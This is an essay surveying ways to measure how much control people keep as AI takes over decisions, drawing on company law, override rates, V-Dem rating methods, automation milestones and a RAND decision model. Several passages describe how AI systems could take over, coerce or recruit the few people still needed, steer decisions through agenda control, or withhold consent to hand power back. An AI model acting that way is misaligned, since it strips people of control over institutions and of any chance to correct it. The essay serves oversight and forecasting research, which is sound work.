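Company lawyers have had to identify the people behind a decision for much longer. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. A shadow director can owe the company some of a director's duties and can share the blame if it collapses. The rule stops someone from running a company through nominees while avoiding a director's responsibilities.

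The courts look at behaviour over time. In the *Deverell* case in 2000, the Court of Appeal held that a person can be a shadow director without controlling every part of the business, even if the board keeps some discretion. Something that looks like advice can count as a direction if the board habitually acts on it. In *Ultraframe* in 2005, the High Court added that a governing majority of the board must habitually follow the person's directions, so one obedient director is not enough.

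The Act's definition of a shadow director refers to a "person", which in British law covers human beings and bodies such as companies, but not software. Until Parliament changed the law, a question about whether a British court will find that an AI system was a shadow director would therefore very probably resolve No, however much boards relied on AI. A board might even follow an AI system on pricing, hiring and investment for years, which would seem to satisfy the factual part of the test. In Diella's case, by contrast, a question could resolve Yes without the AI having control.

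The test could still cover people who use AI to direct a board. If a parent company sets an AI system's goals and tells a subsidiary's directors to follow the system's recommendations, the parent is giving the instructions. A developer that sells the same system to thousands of companies is much less likely to meet the test, because it hasn't told any particular board what to do.

A question writer could borrow the factual part, leave out the word "person", and ask whether most directors of large companies habitually follow an AI system's recommendations on major investments. This comes much closer to measuring real control than asking who sits on the board. However, the Act sensibly exempts people whose professional advice the directors follow. Boards nearly always do what their tax advisers recommend, but the advisers don't run the company. Because the exemption covers a whole class of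 advisers, applying it doesn't require separating deference from good advice, which a forecaster would need to do to work out how much control people have kept.

### What a low override rate can mean

The obvious approach is to count how often people depart from the advice, and some of the published figures are low. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) examines software that sorted jobseekers into three groups entitled to different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report domestic violence, and *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that officers accepted its rating about 95% of the time.

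It is tempting to conclude that the software is in charge. But in the simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior overrules a proposal when she is informed and prefers something else, so the override rate is E × (1 − α). The same rate can come from very different offices:

| | Careful office | Deferential office |
|---|---|---|
| Official knows enough to judge the case (E) | 50% | 10% |
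| Advice matches what she would choose if informed (α) | 90% | 50% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Cases that end as she would have chosen | 95% | 55% |

The table assumes that the AI always has a recommendation. In the deferential office, the official would have rejected almost half the decisions if she had understood them, but nobody could tell this from the 5%.

A low override rate can have other causes. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts overrulings has to correct for self-censorship, since subordinates don't propose what they know their superior will reject. An AI system trained on an official's past approvals would do the same, so the official could have great influence without ever overruling it. A superior may also let minor matters go even when she knows better, saving her interventions for important ones. Her override rate would be low, but she could overrule more often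 whenever she liked.

Experiments can separate some of these possibilities. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's assessment of the risk that an arrested person would miss court or commit another crime. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. So if the judge and the algorithm usually agreed, it was largely because they would have agreed anyway. An agreement rate can't measure the algorithm's influence without such a comparison.

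Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a screening tool to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of the risk scores it displayed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families and evidently used it. This is good evidence that staff do not always defer to software, at least in an office where people knew the work before the software was introduced.

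Frequent overrides aren't necessarily a good sign either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges had real control, so all their overrides should count when the question is who decides, but most should count against human oversight when the question is whether it improves decisions.

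An organisation could measure its own E by deliberately repeating the Allegheny accident. It would plant recommendations that an informed official would certainly reject, and intercept them before they affected anyone. Officials in the careful office would catch half of the planted errors and those in the deferential office a tenth, even though the two offices have the same ordinary override rate. The planted errors would have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and officials who knew about the test would probably check more carefully than usual.

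## Democracy indices: measuring power when the constitution stays the same

Political scientists have long studied the gap between formal office and actual power within countries. An elected president can pack the courts, frighten journalists and put loyalists in charge of elections without changing any office's title. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* cites an estimate that such takeovers, rather than military coups, caused about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and about 90% in more recent years.

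One of the largest attempts to measure these shifts is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its staff look up facts such as who has the right to vote, and it asks experts on each country, most of them academics, about matters not found in official records. Its Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines two factual measures (the right to vote and whether officials are elected) with expert ratings of free association, free expression and clean elections.

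### Two raters, one country

V-Dem aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country and year. The questions cover specific matters, such as freedom from political killings, rather than democracy as a whole. On that question, a rating of 0 means that killings are systematic, 2 ("somewhat respected") that they are occasional, 3 ("mostly respected") that there are a few isolated cases, and 4 that there are none. Experts may apply the scale differently, so that one rates as "somewhat respected" what another would rate as "mostly respected". *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

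They assume that each country has a true level, z, on a continuous scale that nobody can observe. A rater perceives z with an error of typical size σ, then compares that perception with personal thresholds between the categories. The chance that the rater chooses category k is

Pr(rating = k) = F((upper − z)/σ) − F((lower − z)/σ)

where "lower" and "upper" are the rater's thresholds on either side of k, and F is the cumulative normal distribution. The model estimates each rater's thresholds and σ along with the level of each country.

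Suppose that Mary and Bob rate a country whose true level is 0.5, and that σ is 0.5 for both:

| | Mary | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds between the five categories | −1, 0, 1, 2 | −2, −1, 0, 1 |
| Most likely rating | 2 ("somewhat") | 3 ("mostly") |
| Chance of that rating | 68% | 68% |

Mary and Bob see the same facts equally well and differ only in how they use the words. If Bob's σ were 2, he would give a 3 only 20% of the time, and the model would give his ratings less weight.

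Mary rates the same country lower than Bob does year after year, so the model can estimate the difference between their thresholds. If Mary rated only one country and Bob only another, nobody could tell whether the countries or the raters differed. V-Dem usually has this problem because most experts know only one country well. About 12% of its experts therefore also rate at least one other country over a long period. These "bridge coders" link the scales of raters who have no country in common.

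Since 2015, V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases. They name no country or year, so every expert can rate them. An invented example might read: "Police killed two opposition organisers this year. The interior minister condemned the killings, but prosecutors charged nobody." V-Dem tries to write vignettes that fall near the border between two categories, where strict and lenient raters are most likely to disagree.

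Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the links between countries are still too sparse to solve the problem completely. Where overlap is low, the model starts from the raw average of the ratings and has little information to correct it.

### When a rater's standard changes

In measurement invariance terms, a rating is an indicator, and a shift in a rater's thresholds is a shift in the indicator's intercept. A vignette helps detect this shift because its text stays the same. If Mary's rating of a country falls from 3 to 2 over ten years while her rating of a vignette stays at 3, the country has probably changed. If both ratings fall, her standard has probably changed.

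V-Dem has evidence that raters' standards depend on the period they have in mind. Its experts on the years before 1900 also rate 1900 to 1920, which its other experts rate too. Many of the historical experts give those years higher scores than the other experts do, presumably because they compare them with the less democratic nineteenth century. V-Dem adjusts for the difference. Since 2020 it has also asked new experts on recent politics to rate a few earlier years, such as 1900 and 1950, and their scores now tend to be closer to those of experts who rated the whole period.

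But V-Dem uses vignettes mainly to compare raters with one another. Little and Meng point out that its model assumes each rater's standards stay constant over time. The way V-Dem distributes vignettes also makes that assumption hard to test. According to V-Dem, vignettes are optional, each expert who accepts gets them for a random subset of questions, typically 20%, and staff rewrite vignettes that work badly. If V-Dem draws the subset afresh each year, an expert has only a 4% chance of getting vignettes on the same given question in any two given years.

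Repeating the vignettes would not reveal every kind of drift. A vignette gives raters all the information they need, whereas a real country may look worse because reporters and activists have become better at finding abuses. A rater could apply the same standard to both and still lower the country's rating.

### Incumbents still lose

Little and Meng, writing in 2024, asked whether drift of this kind could explain the widely reported decline of democracy around the world. Average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House had fallen modestly over the previous decade, and both organisations rely on experts. Little and Meng collected indicators that require much less judgment:

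| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often the incumbent party loses an election | No clear trend since 2000 |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | Fell, if anything |
| Whether several parties can compete (0 to 1) | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal | Flat or slightly up |
| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits | No clear trend from 2000 to 2018 |
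| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

An index of 12 indicators, which excluded data on journalists and on attempts to evade term limits, was nearly as high in 2020 as it had ever been. Weighting countries by population made the index fall from about 2018, but this decline depended heavily on India and China.

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between the expert ratings and the indicators, and think both may be partly right. Experts may have become stricter, or seen more bad news, as the press and academics paid more attention to threats to democracy. Or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only experts notice. Little and Meng doubt that the second explanation is enough, because leaders usually undermine democracy to stay in power, and if they had become better at it, they should be winning more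 elections.

This is a good argument, but it assumes that leaders would otherwise be about as popular as before. An unpopular president who would have won 42% of a fair vote might bully the press, get 49% and still lose, and the turnover figures would look normal. Little and Meng recognise this possibility but know of no evidence that leaders have become less popular.

### The reply from V-Dem

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues argue in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the objective indicators measure the wrong aspects of democracy to detect backsliding. In countries where V-Dem records a decline, free expression, censorship and the repression of civil society have often got worse, while the running of elections has changed less.

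Several of the indicators are also too easy to satisfy. One measures competition in legislative elections on seven levels. The first five describe countries where the opposition has no seats, and a country reaches the top level if its largest party wins less than 75% of the seats. A government can therefore do a lot of damage to a democracy before the country's score falls.

Data are also missing for many countries, more often for those that V-Dem rates as undemocratic or declining. China has data on only four of the 12 indicators in Little and Meng's index, yet it scores a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017. That period includes the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, when V-Dem's index gives China 0.10. Little and Meng reply that they designed their index to summarise global trends and that nobody should use it to score a country. This is a fair defence of the turnover figures, which are informative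 by themselves, but averaging inaccurate country scores doesn't necessarily produce an accurate global figure.

An objective indicator can drift as well. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a test for election fraud that looks for suspicious patterns in the digits of reported results. Once researchers had published the method, officials could learn to invent more convincing numbers. Observers applying the test would still all get the same result, but the test would become steadily worse at detecting fraud.

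Both indicators may therefore have drifted, and as with the invented bank's loan files, the figures alone can't settle the dispute. Democracy may have been stable while raters became stricter, or it may have declined while the objective index became too generous. A model can allow for changing standards, as one that Little and Meng mention does for human rights abuses, but somebody first has to name an indicator that has stayed stable. The two sides disagree about whether election turnover qualifies.

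### Testing the raters for gloom

Knutsen and colleagues looked for signs of what they call "bad-vibes bias" in V-Dem's data. They concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter together, the model probably couldn't correct for it. But they expected such a shift to leave traces, and they found none.

If raters had become stricter, one sign would be a fairly uniform decline in ratings. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. This uneven pattern is some evidence against stricter standards, but a uniform change in standards can also affect ratings unevenly. If a rater raises all her thresholds by 0.2, a country at 0.5 might keep its rating of 2 while a country at 0.1 drops to 1. Averaging over many raters and questions would smooth out some of this unevenness, but probably not all.

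Another test looked at whether experts had revised their old ratings, since someone who had become stricter might lower them. Fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any of the ratings in question, and those who did weren't systematically more pessimistic. However, an expert who applied a stricter standard to new years without revising the old ones would pass this test and still produce the bias that Little and Meng describe.

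Little and Meng also suggested that many raters live in the United States and may see its troubles in other countries. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia, 2024) reports that, at Freedom House at least, 72% of analysts were outside the United States in 2022.

Little and Meng's rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, welcomes the tests but notes that none directly addresses a bias that changes over time. It also asks why leaders aren't staying in power longer if they have weakened people's rights. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, tries a middle way, using observable facts to predict expert scores. It finds a small decline, well within the margin of error. This method has the same weakness as an old crosswalk between job codes, since it relies on past links between facts and scores, and clever autocrats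 may have broken those links.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far of whether pessimism about democracy worldwide affects experts' judgments of their own country. Of the 334 V-Dem experts surveyed, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half answered a question about the global trend before one about their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If pessimism has this effect, the first group should judge their own country more negatively.

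On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), the first group rated their own country's trend at 0.31 and the second at 0.35. This difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 0.11 lower in the first group to 0.02 higher. Oddly, thinking about global democracy first did make experts more pessimistic about restaurants in their country, by 0.08.

The experiment eases concern about the effect of question order, but much less about the effect of ten years of bad news. Nearly all the experts were already pessimistic, so a one-minute reminder may have added little. The interval also does not rule out a moderate effect.

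Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' outlook with how their ratings had changed between 2012 and 2023. Experts' views about their own country predicted the changes better than their views about the world did. In a simulation, the typical predicted change per indicator, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.03 for a group with the experts' actual, mostly pessimistic views of the global trend and +0.04 for a group that was as optimistic as the experts were pessimistic.

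Marquardt and colleagues call this relationship small, and it is small compared with the whole scale. But the real ratings fell by only 0.03 on average, and a neutral group, halfway between the two, would have had a predicted change of about zero. The association is therefore big enough to account for the whole average decline. It may not be the cause, because experts who watched their own countries deteriorate may have become gloomy about the world as a result. Repeating the same vignettes over several years would help to answer part of this open question.

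### Applying the method to control over AI

A project that wanted to track how much control people keep over lending, hiring or government could borrow many of these methods. It would need vignettes from the start, before anyone's standards shifted. One might describe a bank whose officers can read every file and reject one AI recommendation in 20, but usually have two minutes for each case. Experts would rate the officers' control from 0 to 4, then rate the same text again every few years alongside real banks.

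With AI, the likelier danger is that raters become more lenient. People who have worked with AI for ten years may regard a quick glance at its recommendation as a serious review. Suppose a rater's thresholds all fall by one point over ten years, while actual control also falls by one point:

| | 2027 | 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of levels that the rater scores as 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| True level of control at a real bank | 1.5 | 0.5 |
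| Rating of the real bank | 3 | 3 |
| Rating of a vignette whose level is 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

The ratings of the real bank stay the same, and only the ratings of the vignette show that the raters' standard has dropped. Over a longer period the vignette could stop making sense, because a rater in 2045 who has never met a loan officer might not know what to imagine.

Overlapping raters are just as useful. When one expert replaces another, both should rate the same few years, and newcomers should also rate some earlier cases from archived evidence. Keeping raters' names secret would be sensible too. V-Dem does this partly because governments have an interest in influencing their scores, and AI companies and the firms that use their products would have a similar interest.

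Such a project should publish expert ratings next to indicators that need little judgment, such as the share of planted errors that officials catch, without merging them into one number. If the two diverge, something has probably drifted, and records of particular events could help explain what happened. Democratic Erosion (2025) recommends event data for showing how erosion unfolds on the ground, though such data are hard to compare across countries.

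An index of human control that smooths scores across years could also hide a sudden loss of control. Pemstein and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried models for V-Dem that assume each year resembles the last. These models gave Germany scores that were too high for the years of the Holocaust, which every rater had put in the lowest category, because the country's good post-war scores pulled the estimates up. V-Dem's current model doesn't make this assumption.

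Fixed thresholds are risky in forecasting questions that use an index like V-Dem's. According to V-Dem's *Download the data*, comparing index values from different releases can be misleading, because experts add data every year and may revise old ratings. Suppose the 2026 release gives a country 0.52 for 2025, and a question asks whether its score for 2035 will be below 0.50. If the 2036 release gives 0.47 for 2025 and 0.49 for 2035, the question resolves Yes even though the country has improved. A better question is whether the 2035 score will be lower than the 2025 score in the same release. The question can also require that the uncertainty ranges don't overlap, which V-Dem's *Methodology* treats as a sign of a real difference.

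### Raters who use AI

V-Dem's method depends on raters making partly independent mistakes, and those mistakes may become less independent. Seraphine Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, has proposed that a language model supply V-Dem's experts with background information, sources and provisional ratings to check. This would make it easier to see what a rating is based on, which V-Dem's experts don't currently record. But experts who start from the same draft will tend to repeat its mistakes.

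If the errors of each pair of raters have a correlation of 0.6, the average of five raters is only as precise as that of about 1.5 independent raters. The V-Dem model would treat the five raters' agreement as a sign of reliability, making its estimates look more certain when they should look less certain. And if the developer updated the AI system, all five raters could become stricter or more lenient at once, a kind of shift that Knutsen and colleagues concede their model probably can't correct.

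Replacing the experts with AI wouldn't remove bias. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García used two language models to rate V-Dem's indicators and found that the models had biases of their own. Ratings of human control over AI also involve a conflict of interest, because raters who use AI may be rating the company that developed it.

Vignettes offer less protection with AI raters than with human ones. An AI system may have seen the published vignettes and their usual ratings in training, so it could keep giving the expected answers while its judgments of real cases changed. Keeping some vignettes secret would help. A project could also store a copy of one AI system and run it on new evidence every year. The copy's standards would stay fixed, which no human rater can promise, but by 2040 it would be judging institutions and technology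 that didn't exist when its developer trained it.

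## Milestones that ask what would happen without the humans

An index of human control needs experts to judge who is really deciding. Some recent proposals use a more concrete measure, based on how much work would still get done if the people left. Such milestones need to mention few job titles or offices, because it doesn't matter what the people are called.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the main argument for tracking this. It argues that economies, cultures and states have mostly served people because they depended on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. If AI does this work more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to rely on it, and people will lose influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason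 to listen to its citizens, much like one funded by oil. People could still vote or boycott a company, but with less effect. Meanwhile, GDP could grow quickly, so the usual statistics would look healthy.

This argument is plausible but incomplete. Pensioners do little paid work and still have plenty of political influence, so people don't have to be economically useful to have power. But pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's work, and there has not yet been a country that could do without human work altogether.

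### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines three thresholds that apply to any sector of the economy:

- *Adequacy* is the first time that removing all the people would cut output by less than 100%, so that machines can just barely keep going alone.
- *Parity* is the first time that removing the AI would slow the sector down more than removing all the people.
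- *Supremacy* is the first time that removing the people would increase output.

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because yields would fall to zero without people to operate the tractors, even though losing the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%. Chess has passed supremacy, because a person who teams up with a chess program adds expense without improving its play.

Let Y be a sector's output when people and AI work together, P its output with people alone, and A its output with AI alone. Removing the people costs 1 − A/Y, and removing the AI costs 1 − P/Y. Adequacy then means A > 0, parity means A > P, and supremacy means A > Y. An invented AI company might pass the thresholds like this, with progress in arbitrary units:

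| Year | Together (Y) | People alone (P) | AI alone (A) | Loss without people | Loss without AI | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 40% | None |
| 2028 | 150 | 60 | 3 | 98% | 60% | Adequacy |
| 2030 | 300 | 60 | 90 | 70% | 80% | Parity |
| 2031 | 1,000 | 60 | 1,050 | None (5% gain) | 94% | Supremacy |

At parity, the company would still lose 70% of its progress without its staff, so it has no reason to fire them.

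Parity doesn't depend on Y. It compares AI alone with people who have no AI, so AI can reach it partly because people are out of practice. Supremacy compares AI alone with people who use AI.

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, calls milestones based on paid work "self-polluting", because jobs shift towards whatever AI can't yet do. Cotra's thresholds avoid this because they apply to a sector's whole output rather than to particular tasks, so they cover whatever work people are doing at the time.

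Cotra applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chips, factories and power plants. In research, parity comes when a leading AI company would lose more by removing its AI agents than by firing all its technical staff. According to Planned Obsolescence, in April 2026 Cotra expected research adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't have been totally shocked if it had already happened. She thought parity could follow a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, so around 2031. She expected the last step to be short because parity would in effect give the field millions of researchers instead of thousands.

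Cotra thought the remaining progress in production would mainly require using AI in enough places and building enough robots. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, human involvement would worsen the results of any physical task with a measurable outcome, including war, and AI systems could easily take over the world.

Small differences in wording can change when these milestones are reached. In January, Cotra defined the full automation of AI research as the point at which firing all "members of technical staff" would slow the leading company's progress by less than 25%. This test is stricter than parity, but "member of technical staff" is a job title, so a company could change the result by giving people new titles or hiring contractors. A definition that covers everyone who does the research is safer.

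*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is close to parity for coding. But the company's preference also depends on salaries and the price of AI, so a price cut could trigger the milestone even if the AI didn't improve.

### If everyone dropped dead

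*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a more drastic milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and power plants, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The milestone bears directly on the risk of extinction, because AI systems that wiped out humanity before reaching it would also destroy themselves.

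The test covers what companies have deployed as well as what AI can do. If people still maintained the power stations, AI might know how to take over the work but have no robots in place to do it. Planned Obsolescence presents this as a strength, because Cotra expects the AI industry to automate itself almost as soon as it can.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening, with a median of 50 years. His main objection concerns robots, whose hands are much clumsier than ours. Durability matters too, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow isn't worth buying. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable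 copies. Six years before the debate, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots mainly lack good brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. She also points out that AI might do without robots, perhaps by using tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee's preferred indicator is the number of humanoid robots, along with their cost and how easy they are to repair. That number can mislead, because, as Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes, it is easy to keep doubling from a few hundred units, and most buyers so far want the robots for research or marketing rather than useful work.

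Lee also objects that much knowledge isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks, because thousands of workers know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could relearn the rest by trial and error.

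Lee also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the remainder, since it is cheaper to pay somebody to unload a self-driving truck than to build a robot that can. This is a strong argument against early self-sufficiency, which requires AI to do every essential task, but a much weaker argument that people will stay in control. Lee accepts that, a decade or longer before robots could replace everyone, AI could in theory run a whole society by giving orders to people who wear cameras and earpieces, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Every factory in such a society would still stop without its human workers, even though they made none of the decisions.

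People could also stay in charge after they are no longer needed. A company's owners, for example, might go on choosing what it makes long after AI does all the work. A milestone about whether people are needed can therefore be badly wrong about whether they are in charge, or vice versa. Cotra recognises this, and thinks AI could plausibly take over the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

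For this reason, she would like somebody to map the whole AI industry and track how many people it needs to keep running. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. A fall to a few thousand would be alarming, because an AI system might be able to coerce or recruit that many. Lee thinks the number will stay much higher, since a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody on site.

### Evidence for a removal nobody will carry out

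No company will fire all its researchers to see what happens, so forecasters who use these milestones will need substitutes for that experiment. Cotra warns that adequacy will be especially hard to notice, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AI that can barely do it.

An outage removes the AI for a few hours, and a company-wide holiday removes most of the people for a few days while agents keep running. Both are useful natural experiments but too short. Suppose agents left alone make 80% of normal progress in the first week, because people have already planned the work, and their progress halves each week after that as they get stuck. The measured loss from removing people would be 20% in a one-week trial and 87% in a twelve-week trial.

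Short trials probably have the opposite bias when they remove the AI. A team that loses its agents without warning might get almost nothing done that day, but over a year it would hire people, relearn old skills and lose much less. So short trials tend to make people look less necessary than they are and AI more necessary, and both errors make parity look closer. (If the team simply does the postponed work the next day, an outage will understate the loss instead.)

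Strikes remove people for longer. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a new ruler could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective by replacing people with AI workers. If a dockers' strike once closed a port and a similar strike ten years later barely slows it, the port has almost certainly become less dependent on dockers. But managers usually keep working during a strike and can still tell the AI what to do. Workers who know that AI can replace them may also stop striking, so this evidence could disappear when it would be most informative.

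Some workplaces ban AI, for instance to protect secrets, and others may lose access when a supplier or government cuts them off. Comparing them with workplaces that have AI would probably understate what AI contributes, because an organisation will ban AI more readily if it has little to lose.

A company could get better evidence from trials in which it took AI away from randomly chosen teams for several months, while agents elsewhere did whole projects without human help. The trials would still test only part of the company, because the teams could use software that colleagues wrote with AI, and the agents could use ideas that human colleagues had recently come up with. In a power station, where a trial could be dangerous, operators could log every time a person had to step in. If no one had to for a year, including during storms and breakdowns, that would be good evidence that the station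 could run without people.

Researchers can also estimate AI's contribution without removing anyone. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying model performance, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The team's estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

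Lifland and colleagues calculate from these estimates that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. If Anthropic's researchers could still work at the old pace without AI, removing it would slow current progress by 1 − 1/1.7, or 41%. Parity would then require agents alone to maintain at least 59% of the current pace. Removing AI would probably slow progress by more than 41%, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries and are used to having help. Agents could then reach parity at a lower pace, but we can't tell from a measured speedup how much they would do alone.

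Even a very large speedup doesn't show that AI could do the work without humans. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress implies a far greater boost to each researcher. Some progress comes from extra computing power, so research methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If discoveries depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, she estimates roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at 12, although METR's first study showed how wrong people can be about their own speedup. Tractors have given farmers a similar boost but still can't run a farm without them.

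### Counting the groups that can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) consider decisions instead of output. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if the group does what the coalition's members want whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

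Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo run a licensing office and that any two of them can approve an application. The office then brings in an AI system and changes the rule:

| Who has to agree to an approval | Minimal coalitions | Size | Can people approve without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two officials | Ana and Ben; Ana and Cleo; Ben and Cleo | 2 | Yes |
| Any two officials, and the AI | Each of those pairs with the AI | 3 | No |
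| Any two of Ana, Ben and the AI | Ana and Ben; Ana and the AI; Ben and the AI | 2 | Yes, if both agree |
| The AI | The AI | 1 | No |

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures, which are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how big the minimal ones are, and who is in them. The example shows why one needs all three. When the AI's agreement becomes compulsory, the minimal size rises from two to three, which could pass for wider consultation. Only the membership shows that no group of people can approve anything by itself any more. (Two officials can still block an approval, but so can the AI alone.)

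Voting power can also be measured by how often each vote changes the outcome. If every combination of votes is equally likely, an official's vote under the original rule changes the outcome half the time, when the other two officials disagree with each other. Under the new rule, the AI must also approve, so an official's vote changes the outcome only a quarter of the time. The AI's vote changes the outcome whenever at least two officials approve, which is half the time. By this measure, the AI has twice as much voting power as any official, though it can't approve anything alone either.

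Moon and Boudreaux argue that people can lose agency in three ways. An organisation can remove them from decisions, as when the AI takes Cleo's place. It can give AI a say in those decisions, as in both rules that mix officials with the AI. Or AI can control the agenda by shaping which options people see.

Agenda control can be complete even if people vote freely. Suppose the three officials have money for one project and rank the options like this:

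- Ana prefers roads to schools, and schools to clinics.
- Ben prefers schools to clinics, and clinics to roads.
- Cleo prefers clinics to roads, and roads to schools.

In a straight vote between two projects, roads beat schools, schools beat clinics, and clinics beat roads, each by two votes to one. If an AI system draws up a shortlist of two, it can determine which project wins. For example, it can make clinics win by shortlisting clinics and roads. Any two officials can still decide between the options on the shortlist, so a list of decisive coalitions for that vote would be the same as before.

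In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Three people who act only when they are unanimous also fit this description, so the end state is alarming only if the coalition leaves people out. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says people might be unable to reverse this end state because AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from every institution that relied on it would be costly. He and Moon therefore recommend minimum levels of human participation in important decisions and regular checks on whether an organisation could go back to deciding for itself.

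To use the model, one has to know who has a say and how the votes combine, and then treat each vote as the voter's own. That last assumption fails if officials simply follow the AI. Suppose the licensing office keeps its original rule and uses AI only for advice. If each official independently votes with the AI 90% of the time, at least two of them do so in

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97%

of cases. Majority voting usually corrects individual mistakes, but here it makes the AI's advice prevail even more often. All the decisive coalitions still consist of people, so the model's measures show no loss of agency, much as a bank's signature rate can stay the same while its officers lose real control. Boudreaux suggests also watching how often people override AI and how much time they have to decide. Those are sensible additions, although a low override rate can just mean that the AI gives good advice.

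To tell good advice from blind deference, one would have to know how the officials would have done without the advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) turns this comparison into a formal index for one person. The index is what the person could have achieved without the AI minus what they can expect after relying on it, both judged by their original goals. If someone could have achieved 60 alone and can expect 75 with advice, the index is −15, which is a gain. If reliance on bad advice leaves them with 40, the index is 20. They might consult the AI equally often in both cases. The index doesn't cover AI that changes what people want, and nobody can directly observe how someone's life would have gone without AI.

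### Using AI is not the same as losing control

David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has a related objection to many proposed measures of disempowerment. They show how much people use AI, but using AI can give people more power. If everyone has AI write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost anything important and may be getting far more done. Boudreaux feels his own agency has grown because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to make. But he writes down his own ideas before asking a model, because he worries he'll tend to accept whatever it gives him.

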